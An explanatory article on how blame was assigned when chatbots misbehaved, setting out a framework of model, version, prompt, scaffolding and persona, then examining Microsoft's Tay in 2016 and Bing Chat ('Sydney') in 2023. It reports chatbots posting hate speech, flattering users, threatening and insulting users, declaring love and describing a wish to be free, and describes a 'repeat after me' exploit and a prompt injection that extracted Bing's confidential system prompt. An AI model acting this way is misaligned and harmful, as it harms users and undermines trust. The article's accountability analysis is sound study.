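# Who was blamed when misbehaving chatbots were withdrawn, rolled back or replaced

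## What can be blamed and what can be changed when a chatbot misbehaves

Since 2016 several companies have withdrawn, restricted, rolled back or replaced a chatbot after it behaved badly in public. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day of its launch in 2016, and in 2023 it restricted Bing Chat, which had called itself Sydney to some users. In 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because the update made the model flatter people. The same year xAI briefly disabled Grok after it posted antisemitic remarks on X. By 2026 similar disputes had spread to agents, which carry out tasks on a computer as well as talk.

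Companies, journalists and users have disagreed about whether to blame the model, one version of it, a persona, a prompt, the users, an employee or the company. "The chatbot malfunctioned" could describe nearly all of these cases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI systems, objects to such explanations because poisoned training data, a hostile user and a badly written prompt call for very different preventive measures.

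### The parts of a deployed chatbot

In an invented case, a furniture shop runs a support chatbot named Fern on its website. A customer asks about a late sofa, and Fern replies, "People like you should not be allowed to order furniture." The shop's managers want to know where the sentence came from.

They could start with the model, the trained network that produces the text. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a model as a function fixed by its architecture, which is the layout of the network, and its weights, which are the numbers the network acquires in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers take a base network already trained on a large body of data and train it further on examples of ideal replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the network writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score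 them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. If one of those signals favoured combative answers, Fern's insult could come from the weights, even though no engineer typed it and a search of the weights would not find it.

The weights may also have changed since last month, so the version that produced the insult may no longer be running when the shop investigates. A version is one released state of a model, and a company can replace it while keeping the product's name. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each with new training. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes a family name such as "GPT-5", which denotes a product line, from a snapshot identifier, which denotes one fixed state. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has used the identifier "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model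 since May 2024. Only two of the nine providers in the paper's sample published a central list showing which snapshot each general name stood for.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company uses one in its Claude apps and revises it periodically, but the revisions do not apply to the API, the interface through which other firms' software reaches the models. The same model can therefore behave differently in the apps and through the API. If an employee at the shop added the line "Be witty, and tease customers who complain" on Friday, the model's weights would stay the same, but its reply to any complaint could change.

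Ordinary software surrounds the model and its prompt. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls the code that assembles a model's input and handles its output scaffolding. This code may combine the system prompt, the customer's message and database records into one text. Classifiers screen messages for abuse, and routers choose which model answers. Abraham and Bucknall group all of this with the system prompt in a "system layer", separate from the weights. They argue that current governance rules focus mainly on the weights, although many changes after release happen in the system layer. At the shop, a programmer may have switched off the abuse filter during maintenance, or the code may have fetched an angry product review and passed it to the model as if it were an instruction.

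Fern is a persona, the named character that customers meet, and no single file contains it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) traces a chatbot's persona to a sequence of design choices, from the selection of training data to the system prompt and the decisions about what users see. Blaming "Fern" therefore doesn't identify which of those choices went wrong. The paper also cites evidence that personas drift significantly within roughly eight turns of conversation, so an insult in the twentieth message might never have appeared in the second.

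The product name covers the whole assembly and can change on a different schedule from the model. On 15 November 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced that Bing Chat would become Microsoft Copilot. Three weeks later, according to Microsoft's *Celebrating the first year of Copilot with significant new innovations* (2023), the company was still testing GPT-4 Turbo, a newer OpenAI model, with selected users before bringing it to Copilot generally. Names also cause trouble for lawyers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability, asks whether "Claude" means the base model, each fine-tuned deployment or each conversation thread.

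Companies control these parts, and often more than one is involved. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, distinguishes the developer, which produces a system, from the deployer, which is responsible for it in use. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents in the database and found that one organisation held both roles in almost 45% of them. OpenAI held both for ChatGPT, as xAI did for Grok, but Microsoft built Bing Chat on a model from OpenAI. The furniture shop also rents its model. This arrangement is awkward because the firm that deploys the system is responsible for it, while the provider decides when the model changes (Facchini, 2026, *Auditing a Moving Target*).

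The customer may also have prompted the misbehaviour. In January 2024, in a real case much like Fern's, the parcel company DPD's chatbot swore after a customer prompted it to. DPD attributed the behaviour to an error after a system update the day before and disabled the AI component (Fortune, 2024). Both explanations can be true, since the chatbot swore in response to the customer's prompt and, if DPD was right, the update caused it to comply.

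Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a chain, which runs from flaws in the system through the circumstances of its use to an error in how the agent reads or carries out a task. An investigator can test one link by changing it and keeping the rest the same. They could, for example, remove the teasing line from Fern's prompt, send the same complaint a hundred times and count the insults, then restore the line and count again. The repetition matters because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. Engineers call this kind of test an ablation. xAI reported ablations on Grok's instructions in its July 2025 post-mortem (a developer's published account of a failure, its causes and its remedies), which Willison (2025) quoted at length. An ablation requires access to the prompt, the code and the exact version of the chatbot, which journalists and users seldom have.

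### What each remedy removes

Once a company decides to act, it has four main remedies, and they leave different things behind.

| Remedy | What the company does | What disappears | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Takes the chatbot offline | Public access | Usually the weights, prompt and code, so the chatbot can return |
| Restriction | Keeps the chatbot running but limits what users can do with it or what it may say | Some topics, features or long conversations | Usually the same weights, with any tendency training gave them |
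| Rollback | Returns users to an earlier version | The newer version, with its improvements as well as its faults | The product name, and any faults the earlier version already had |
| Replacement | Puts a new model or product in the old one's place | The old model or product, as far as users can tell | Sometimes the name, sometimes the model under a new name, sometimes the old weights in storage |

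A prompt change can restrict a chatbot, by adding a line that forbids insults, or repair it, by deleting the line that produced them. Neither changes the model's weights, so a model that learned to be combative keeps that tendency even if it is instructed not to show it. Prompt changes are appealing because they are fast. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery, then on Monday started a rollback that took around 24 hours.

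Withdrawing a chatbot reveals less about the cause of its misbehavior than rolling it back or replacing it. A company might take Fern down because it distrusts the model, because customers keep baiting the chatbot, or to gain time while engineers look for the fault.

Replacing a model may not be final. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it could make old models available again. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

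A new model can also carry the old fault. Facchini asked language models to decide how much to invest in startups whose pitches were identical but whose founders differed in gender, origin and university, and repeated the exercise over 13 months. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs. The models that succeeded retired ones showed the same bias, though its size and form had changed. Facchini explains that some properties belong to a whole class of models, for instance because developers train them on similar data. This makes the bias hard to remove by replacing the model. It would be much easier to get rid of an insult caused by a line that one employee wrote in a prompt, provided nobody copied the line into the new product.

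### Cause, blame and the duty to answer

Causing an output, deserving blame for it and having to answer for it are separate matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the usual conditions for holding a person morally responsible: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences and freedom to choose. The employee who wrote the teasing line helped cause Fern's insult but deserves little blame if nobody could have foreseen it. The shop still owes the customer an explanation and a repair. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected what it took to be Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal said that the chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website" (quoted in Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*) and that the airline had to answer for everything on the site.

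### The questions for each case

The same questions apply to every case from Tay onward. Whom did the developer, the press and the public each blame? What did the company change? Did the change match what the developer publicly said had gone wrong?

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned of barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers, which give us a reason to ask about the developer separately. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits these barriers for machine learning. Several apply to the furniture shop. So many people contributed to Fern that each can blame another. The managers can dismiss the insult as a bug, since all software has bugs. They can also blame Fern, as though a chatbot were a moral agent, and ignore the people who built and configured it.

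The change a company makes may not match the cause it states. The shop's change would match if it blamed the teasing line and deleted it, but not if it blamed the line, kept it and bought a different model. If the shop blamed rude customers and then quietly rewrote the prompt, the change would suggest a cause that its statement left out. A mismatch alone is weak evidence of dishonesty, because companies often have to act before they know the cause, and a filter can stop insults wherever they come from.

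Outsiders can usually compare a company's statements only with its own account of what it did. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers, and none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it was serving was the one described in its safety documents. Prompts are only partly public. Anthropic publishes only one version of the core system prompt for its current models, the one used in some chats with web search turned off.

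Companies rarely explain incidents fully. Richards and colleagues examined 163 news reports that the database's editors had tagged as responses to incidents, and 97% did not meet the database's own definition of an official response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, legislators or other outsiders. Others contained a company's remarks to a journalist or regulator, in which the company often blamed the user or a third party. Only five were official and proactive, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay.

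Evidence about the press and the public comes from analyses of news coverage, collections of posts, and experiments, each skewed in its own way. The AI Incident Database depends on news reports, almost all of them in English, and Richards and colleagues warn that these favour surprising or controversial events. The number of reports per incident, which ranges from one to 58, is a poor measure of public attention because it often depends on how long a single volunteer kept searching. Collected posts over-represent people who post. Experiments can hold the story constant. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked participants which link in a chain of events caused a harm, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) tested mock jurors, 36.3% of whom assigned the AI system itself some fault. But participants in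 both studies judged scenarios that the researchers had written rather than real scandals. The evidence also varies by chatbot case, from a detailed post-mortem, heavy news coverage and a study of users' posts to a short company statement and a handful of articles. Where nobody collected the public's reactions, we don't know whom the public blamed.

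## 2016: Microsoft blames Twitter users for Tay and takes it offline

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later, after it had praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and insulted women. The company blamed users. Tay came back online briefly on 30 March, which Microsoft blamed on a researcher's mistake, and then went offline for good. In December Microsoft introduced a new chatbot called Zo without mentioning Tay.

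### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay had the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24. According to *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), teams from Microsoft's Fuse Labs and Bing built it on the technology behind XiaoIce, a chatbot with millions of users in China. The software could store common conversations, search them for possible answers and rank the results during a chat. Improvisational comedians helped write material for Tay, which told jokes, shared horoscopes and commented on photographs. Microsoft expected it to improve by talking to people, and its Twitter profile read, "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets."

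Journalists who tried Tay in the first hours found it rude, funny and sometimes confusing, much like a real teenager. Users then started asking it about race and politics. Tay used an obscene insult for Zoë Quinn, a game designer already targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign, and repeated a white supremacist slogan when a user asked it to. Microsoft deleted some of the most offensive tweets and then shut the account, which had by then posted more than 96,000 times, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019). Tay signed off with "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx" (Snopes, 2016).

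### Learning or dictation

Two features of Tay could lead it to tweet abuse. It learned from conversations, so hostile users could in principle change how it spoke to everyone else. It also had a "repeat after me" game, in which it posted whatever the user typed next.

BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay. When Tay declined to comment, the user started the repeating game and dictated a remark, which Tay repeated. Tay could also circle a face in a photograph and add a caption, which was harmless until users sent in pictures of Hitler. Word spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, and more people joined in once they saw that Tay would post almost anything.

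One security blogger thought that learning had almost nothing to do with Tay's objectionable tweets. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), the blogger reported going through tens of thousands of tweets and finding that the objectionable ones were almost always text that users had told Tay to repeat. Users would then publish a screenshot of only the last line, leaving out the instruction. The Verge also searched Tay's tweets and traced many of the nastiest to copying.

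Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, wrote on his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) that the root cause was poor software testing. He rejected what he called the "blame AI" argument, that an AI will learn racism from anyone who trolls it for long enough. He inferred from Tay's behaviour that Microsoft had used ALICE, an open-source library of conversation rules, or something similar. He also concluded that Microsoft's engineers had added rules to thwart trolls but had left in an old rule that made the bot repeat things.

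Tay also gave offensive answers that nobody had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism", according to an account in the AI Incident Database. When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it "was made up". Trolls may not have taught Tay these answers either. New America's analysis traces such replies to word associations in both Microsoft's training material and what users later fed Tay. One commentary that Thomas recommended called Tay "toxic before human contact", because Microsoft had filtered the training text too little.

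The evidence for dictation is the strongest of the three, because anyone could read the instruction in the thread above the offending tweet. Nobody outside Microsoft could tell how much of the rest came from the training text and how much from that day's users. Microsoft could stop dictation by deleting a rule, but cleaning the training text would mean rebuilding much of Tay, and protecting it from hostile users would mean giving up some of the learning the company had advertised.

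### Microsoft's changing explanation

In its first comment, on 24 March, Microsoft blamed nobody in particular. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reports that the company told Business Insider, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," and said it was making adjustments. Snopes printed a longer version of the comment, in which Microsoft linked the responses to the kind of interactions Tay was having but did not describe an attack.

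Microsoft's next statement blamed users. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*, a spokesperson said the company had taken Tay offline because of "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". The spokesperson mentioned no fault in the software. X also blamed users a decade later, when Grok produced sexualised images.

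On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published a longer account, *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He apologised for the tweets and wrote that they did not represent Microsoft or how it had designed Tay. He still blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people", but now added that the attack had exploited a vulnerability in Tay and that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

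In that last phrase, Lee accepted responsibility only for failing to predict what happened, not for the tweets themselves or for the decisions to let Tay repeat strangers' words, to have it learn in public and to release it on Twitter. He also never said what the vulnerability was, as the BBC's Dave Lee pointed out in *Tay*, so readers couldn't check whether the repair Microsoft was working on would address the problem.

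The users' efforts were only partly "coordinated". Users of 4chan and 8chan swapped screenshots and instructions, according to a reporter whom Neff and Nagy quote, but other people simply noticed what Tay would do and tried it for themselves.

Whether Microsoft could have foreseen the abuse matters more, because people are usually blamed only for what they could have foreseen. Lee pointed to extensive filtering, user studies with diverse groups and stress tests. The company had also prepared safe answers on some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, whom a New York police officer had put in a chokehold in 2014. These precautions count in Microsoft's favour, but they also show that it expected people to steer Tay towards offensive topics. Earlier research had given it reason to expect this. Neff and Nagy cite a 2001 study which found that people tended to dominate chatbots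 and be rude to them, and later work found regular swearing and sexual language. Such users would obviously target a function that posts a stranger's words under the company's name.

Lee's confidence came partly from XiaoIce, which some 40 million people in China were using, though he had wondered whether a similar chatbot would succeed in a "radically different cultural environment". Neff and Nagy observe that functionally similar code worked well on Chinese networks, which were less public, but became a "racist sociopath" among American users. New America's analysis adds that China restricts speech more. XiaoIce's record was therefore poor evidence that Tay would be safe on Twitter, though it suggests that the underlying technology did not produce hate speech in every setting where Microsoft used it.

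Lee ended with a condition for Tay's return that also concerned users' intentions. Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could "better anticipate malicious intent that conflicts with our principles and values".

### The argument over users and designers

Before Lee wrote anything, Quinn had responded to Tay's insult by tweeting that the trouble lay with "content neutral algorithms" and that designers had failed if they did not ask how somebody could use their product to hurt people. On 24 March, Caroline Sinders, a researcher who worked with chatbots, made the case at more length in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (2016). Sinders considered it a design flaw if users could teach a bot racism, and held the designers responsible. Because Twitter had a long history of harassment, especially of women, Sinders called releasing a bot that talked to people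 there without preparing for it "a large oversight on Microsoft's part". Sinders also argued that Microsoft could not dismiss the result as a bug, because the company had put the behaviour into public-facing software.

Under this argument, the people who typed the slurs are still guilty, but their guilt doesn't reduce Microsoft's, because a company that can expect some users to behave badly has to design for it.

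In *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, a post for the Future of Life Institute, Matt Scherer (2016) was more sympathetic to the engineers. Scherer argued that programming in all the rules of politeness in advance would be exceptionally difficult, because they vary between cultures and situations and change over time. Scherer also argued that limiting what a system can learn might keep out good lessons along with bad ones, and that a notice asking people not to send racist tweets would not have stopped the trolls.

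He nevertheless saw three problems with putting most of the blame on whoever "taught" the system. It can be hard to trace where a system learned something, and Tay had sent nearly 100,000 tweets in less than a day. If the behaviour came from thousands of small contributions, it might be unfair to hold any one contributor legally responsible. Some people may also teach a system without meaning to, or without knowing that it is observing them. Scherer expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption. His argument is strongest for learned behaviour. In the "repeat after me" cases, the source was easy to trace because the user's instruction appeared directly above Tay's reply.

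Two scholars who both wanted people to be held responsible for what machines do disagreed about Lee's apology. In a radio commentary some weeks later, David Gunkel called it "unsatisfying". He argued that Microsoft had first blamed its users and then taken responsibility only for failing to anticipate the outcome, which still made the hate speech itself Tay's fault. He compared the company to a parent apologising for a teenage daughter and giving her a time-out. He worried that people were beginning to accept "the computer's fault" as an explanation.

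Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and ethics, quoted the same sentence about full responsibility in *Bot authoring is not tool building* and praised it. She thought Microsoft should have known better, since other bot makers already worked to a higher standard. But the company "took ownership of their mistake", and she wanted powerful firms to set that example. She contrasted Microsoft with developers who refused to take responsibility. Tony Veale had insisted that anyone who held him responsible for his Twitter bots did not understand agency. Alex Champandard, an AI developer, had argued that nobody blames Photoshop for what its users make.

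Bryson rejected the Photoshop comparison because Photoshop is a tool people use to make their own things. If Microsoft had sold a kit for making bots and 4% of customers had made abusive ones, we might condemn those customers while still discussing whether to regulate the kit. But Tay was a single bot that Microsoft had made itself and invited the public to talk to, so Bryson called it "strictly Microsoft's creation and responsibility".

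Gunkel and Bryson disagreed mainly about whether Lee had accepted responsibility for Tay, and less about who should. Gunkel read Lee's wording closely and found an admission of poor foresight. Bryson gave more weight to a large company publicly accepting responsibility when others in the field would not. Gunkel's reading fits the text better, because Lee specified what Microsoft took responsibility for and did not include the tweets.

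### Whom the press blamed

*Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) measured how news outlets assigned the blame. The study covered 56 stories about Tay from thirteen outlets, including El País, The Guardian and The Verge. Three coders classified each story, and their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 (corrected for chance, where 1 is complete agreement).

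Half of the stories presented the incident mainly as a matter of responsibility, and nearly three in four included an attempt to find a culprit. None focused mainly on morality or economic consequences. The coders recorded who was responsible, what had caused the failure and who had suffered from it.

| What the coders recorded | Answer in the story | Share of the 56 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible | Twitter users | 40% |
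| | Microsoft | 17% |
| What caused the failure | An orchestrated attack by users | About a third |
| | Interaction between users and Tay's software | 18% |
| | A failure of Tay's machine-learning code | 14% |
| Who was harmed | Tay, as a human being or "baby robot" | 33% |
| | Women and the ethnic and religious groups Tay insulted | 12% |
| | AI as a technology | 9% |
| | Twitter users or humans in general | 9% |
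| | Microsoft | 5% |

About 22 stories held users responsible, and nine or ten held Microsoft responsible. Journalists were nearly three times as likely to portray the chatbot as a victim as to portray the people it had insulted as victims. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues found no explicit discussion of hate speech and its effects on people, or of the law. In the typical story, malicious users attacked a vulnerable chatbot, and Microsoft then had to disconnect it. Casting Tay as the victim made the users the natural offenders and let Microsoft appear to have stepped in responsibly.

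Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the press adopted Microsoft's account. They cite the many stories that described an orchestrated attack, as Lee had, and the 21% that repeated remarks by the chief executive, Satya Nadella, at Microsoft's annual developer conference. Nadella spoke of building technology that gets "the best of humanity and not the worst". Microsoft plausibly influenced the press, but that doesn't explain all the coverage. The Verge ran a headline about Twitter teaching Tay to be racist on 24 March, a day before Lee's post. Journalists could see the trolls' messages on Twitter but not Microsoft's design decisions.

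Headlines also make the press seem easier on Microsoft than it was. *Wired* ran the headline "It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk", but the article, which Stanford CIS excerpted, included the law professor Ryan Calo's point that Tay's replies seemed to be its own rather than learned from anyone else. Calo proposed labels to make the source of such replies clearer. BuzzFeed News blamed "the internet" in its headline but described a "dead-simple but glaring flaw" just beneath it. Scherer found that coverage concentrated overwhelmingly on the people who had talked to Tay, although most of the stories he sampled stated or implied that Microsoft should have foreseen the problem. A researcher who codes such stories by their main culprit may therefore record the users and miss the criticism of the company.

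The researchers chose general newspapers from a ranking of the most-read titles in Spain, then added international and technology outlets with a strong reputation there, so the percentages don't represent the American press. The paper gives its sampling period as April to November 2016, which would leave out the first week, when Tay launched, failed and returned. The date may be an error, since the paper also calls 23 March 2016 a Saturday, when it was a Wednesday.

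They distinguish responsibility from accountability. In their view, everyone who interacted with Tay shares responsibility for what it did, and users must answer for the messages they sent. But they hold only Microsoft accountable for Tay's messages, because its staff decided how and where the bot would learn. They say this accountability includes preventing the next failure as well as apologising for the last one, and they complain that the press treated the matter as settled once Microsoft had apologised and disconnected Tay.

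### What Twitter users made of Tay

Neff and Nagy asked a similar question about the public. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay's behaviour and personality, each from a different user and posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They read the tweets for recurring themes, compared their impressions and found two broad reactions.

Some people saw Tay as a naive and vulnerable victim whose tweets reflected the people who had talked to it. One user recalled the saying that it takes a village to raise a child and remarked on what happens when the village is Twitter. Others blamed millennials, the generation Tay was supposed to imitate. One asked why Microsoft should apologise, since Tay had only "held up a mirror" to what people found engaging or funny.

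Others saw Tay as a threat and compared it to Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, or to Ultron, the robot villain from Marvel comics. Some suspected that Tay wanted to learn about human weaknesses so it could control society.

Both reactions make Microsoft's role secondary. Seeing Tay as an innocent corrupted by bad people treats the technology as neutral until they got hold of it, which avoids the question of why Microsoft built a bot that strangers could corrupt in an afternoon. If Tay is an early Skynet, it acts for itself and its makers can no longer control it. Some of the tweets that described Tay as a threat did mention Microsoft, as the creator of a monster or as part of a conspiracy, but the fear was of AI in general. Neither view considers the more ordinary mistake of putting a bot on Twitter with a function that repeated what users told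 it.

Neff and Nagy found both explanations unsatisfying. They proposed the term "symbiotic agency" for what people and software do together. In their view, Tay's outbursts came from several parties, and neither the users nor the program would have produced them alone. This account describes the cause well but is less useful for deciding who should repair the damage, because each contributor can blame another, a problem Nissenbaum warned of.

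Neff and Nagy give no count for either theme, so the 1,000 tweets show which ideas were circulating but not how common each was. They also searched mainly by hashtags about Tay, which people with no strong opinion were less likely to use. It remains uncertain how much of the blame the public assigned to Microsoft in 2016.

### The accidental return and the replacement

Tay's account became public again on the morning of 30 March, before Microsoft had announced any repair. Tay soon got stuck tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest..." over and over to its hundreds of thousands of followers. David Meyer (2016) reported in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* that it was talking to itself and several other accounts at high speed. It also tweeted that it was smoking drugs in front of the police. Meyer noted that this time there was no racism or misogyny.

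Microsoft quickly made the account private. The Independent's *TayTweets* carried its explanation that Tay had been "inadvertently activated on Twitter for a brief period of time" during testing. Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Malfunctioning Chatbot Briefly Returns To Twitter* reported that the company put this down to a researcher's error. Tay had failed without trolls this time, and Microsoft blamed an unnamed employee instead of Twitter users. The remedy matched the stated cause better than it had a week earlier, since switching a bot off is the obvious way to correct switching it on by mistake. But the explanation covers only how Tay got back onto Twitter and doesn't account for the loop.

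Microsoft maintained that Tay was offline only while it made adjustments. OnMSFT's *Microsoft quietly introduces Zo, its latest chatbot, on Kik Messenger* reported that Nadella had emailed the team to "keep pushing". But by December the company had a different chatbot, Zo, which journalists immediately connected to Tay. Fortune (2016) called Tay the new bot's cousin, and eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* treated the launch as a second, more cautious attempt.

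Microsoft did not name Tay in its announcement of a new chatbot, Zo, or in a longer feature on its news site. The announcement, dated 13 December, introduced Zo as a social chatbot built on the technology of XiaoIce and Rinna, Microsoft's successful bots in China and Japan (Microsoft, 2016). The feature called Zo "the next chapter" and traced the company's chatbots from XiaoIce in 2014 to Rinna in 2015 and then to Zo. Lee had promised to apply the lessons of Tay, and the feature would have been a natural place to list them, but it gave other details instead, such as the length of one conversation with Zo (9 hours and 53 minutes).

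One sentence in the feature does seem to allude to the scandal. Zo, like Tay, learned from people, but it had "strong checks and balances in place to protect her from exploitation". This wording still presents users as the danger and the chatbot as needing protection from them.

Microsoft's changes fit its critics' diagnosis better than its own. Tay had run on Twitter, Snapchat, GroupMe and Kik, whereas Zo began on Kik alone, a messaging app where a bad reply would not appear on a public timeline. Zo also avoided whole subjects. When asked about Donald Trump, it replied, "People can say some awful things when talking politics so I don't discuss." eWeek reported that Zo was harder to trick into objectionable comments. Microsoft could not reform the trolls, so it restricted the bot and released it somewhere less exposed, much as Quinn and Sinders had said a designer should. It is unclear whether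 Microsoft removed the repeating function or changed how the software learned, because neither announcement explained the checks. Microsoft would also restrict Bing Chat in 2023.

The restrictions did not always work, and they also blocked some harmless conversation. In July 2017, during a conversation about healthcare, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was very violent. A year later Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin complained in Quartz that Zo shut down any mention of the Middle East, the Quran or the Torah, however innocent, but would discuss Christianity. Microsoft closed Zo one platform at a time between March and September 2019 and never brought Tay back.

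## 2023: Microsoft restricts Bing Chat and retires the name Sydney

The next time a Microsoft chatbot misbehaved in public, the company kept it online. Microsoft added a chat feature to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, and within days users were publishing threats, insults and a declaration of love from the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney. On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns, saying that long sessions could confuse the model. The company described Sydney as an old codename for a feature based on earlier models, which was true but incomplete. Some users took Sydney's side and blamed Microsoft for the restrictions.

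### Ten days in February

Microsoft (2023) called the new Bing an "AI copilot for the web". OpenAI supplied the language model, and Microsoft opened a preview to a limited group of testers. The chatbot could search the web during a conversation, so it could find what people had written about it.

A day after the launch, Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, extracted Bing Chat's system prompt with a prompt injection, a message written to override a developer's instructions. Under the rules that Willison quotes, Sydney was to introduce itself as Bing at the start of a conversation, keep the alias "Sydney" secret and refuse to reveal its rules, which were "confidential and permanent". Another user, Marvin von Hagen, tweeted the rules and later asked the chatbot what it thought of him. It found the tweets, called him a potential threat and wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you,"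 according to a post that Stratechery reproduced.

Other users ran into trouble with ordinary questions. One asked where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing, and Bing insisted that it was still 2022 and the film had not come out. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) adds that when the user pointed to the date on a phone, Bing suggested the phone had a virus. Bing then called the user rude and wrote, "You have not been a good user. I have been a good chatbot," as quoted in Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*.

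*A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes a two-hour conversation on the evening of 14 February that reached the front page of The New York Times. The chatbot seemed to have two personas. "Search Bing" resembled a cheerful reference librarian who sometimes got details wrong, and Sydney appeared when the talk turned personal. Roose asked the chatbot to describe, without a filter, its shadow self, Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. It wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. Later it listed engineering a deadly virus among the things its shadow self might want, and a safety filter deleted the message.

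After about an hour, the chatbot said that its name was really Sydney and that it loved Roose. When Roose replied that he was happily married, it told him that he was not. He asked for help buying a rake, and the chatbot helped him before returning to the subject of love.

### The limits and their loosening

Microsoft explained itself in three posts titled *The new Bing & Edge*, dated 15, 17 and 21 February. In the second, it announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation. Microsoft said most people found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

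Users asked Microsoft to bring back longer chats, and four days later it raised the limits to six turns a session and 60 a day. It also announced a test of a setting for choosing between precise, balanced and creative answers. The session limit later rose to 10 turns and then 15, as Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reported, and eventually reached 30.

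Bing also began refusing to discuss certain subjects. When a Bloomberg reporter asked whether she could call it Sydney, it replied that it had nothing to tell her about Sydney and ended the conversation, according to Gizmodo's *Sydney, We Barely Knew You*. It responded the same way when asked about its feelings. Microsoft had changed the system prompt so that the chatbot would not discuss life, existence or sentience and would end a conversation when it disagreed with the user. None of the three posts mentions these changes.

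### What Microsoft blamed

The first post, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* of 15 February, offered two causes for the misbehaviour. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could become confused about which question it was answering. It could also pick up the user's tone.

The first cause places the fault in the model, but only in a temporary state that starting a new session would fix. The user contributed by talking for too long. Microsoft contributed by launching the chatbot with no limit on session length, though the post does not say so explicitly. The explanation is plausible because a language model continues the text it is given, and after many turns most of that text comes from the conversation. It also fits the later evidence that personas drift over a conversation.

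Roose's transcript partly supports Microsoft's claim that long chats led to trouble. The chatbot's outburst about wanting to be alive came in reply to his sixteenth message, just past the length at which Microsoft said trouble began. But that message also asked the chatbot to be "as unfiltered as possible", so the transcript can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the request. Rerunning the chat without one of them might have done so.

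Long conversations explain other incidents less well. Bing revealed its codename in reply to Roose's third message. He asked whether it was Sydney, and it answered, "How did you know that?" A cap of five turns would not have prevented this. Bing threatened von Hagen after it was asked about him and searched the web, which does not require a long conversation.

Under the second cause, tone, more of the blame falls on the user. Microsoft wrote that people had "prompted/provoked" the replies, and that this took so much prompting that most users would never see them. In an interview with Roose, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, spoke of users who "tease" a model down a "hallucinatory path". *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) also quoted the interview. Roose admitted that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone.

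Even so, Microsoft was much gentler with users than it had been over Tay. It did not accuse them of an attack, and it thanked them for testing the limits of the service. In *Microsoft Responds to Feedback About Creepy AI*, Newman credited the company with resisting the urge to blame users, but also remarked "creepy in, creepy out".

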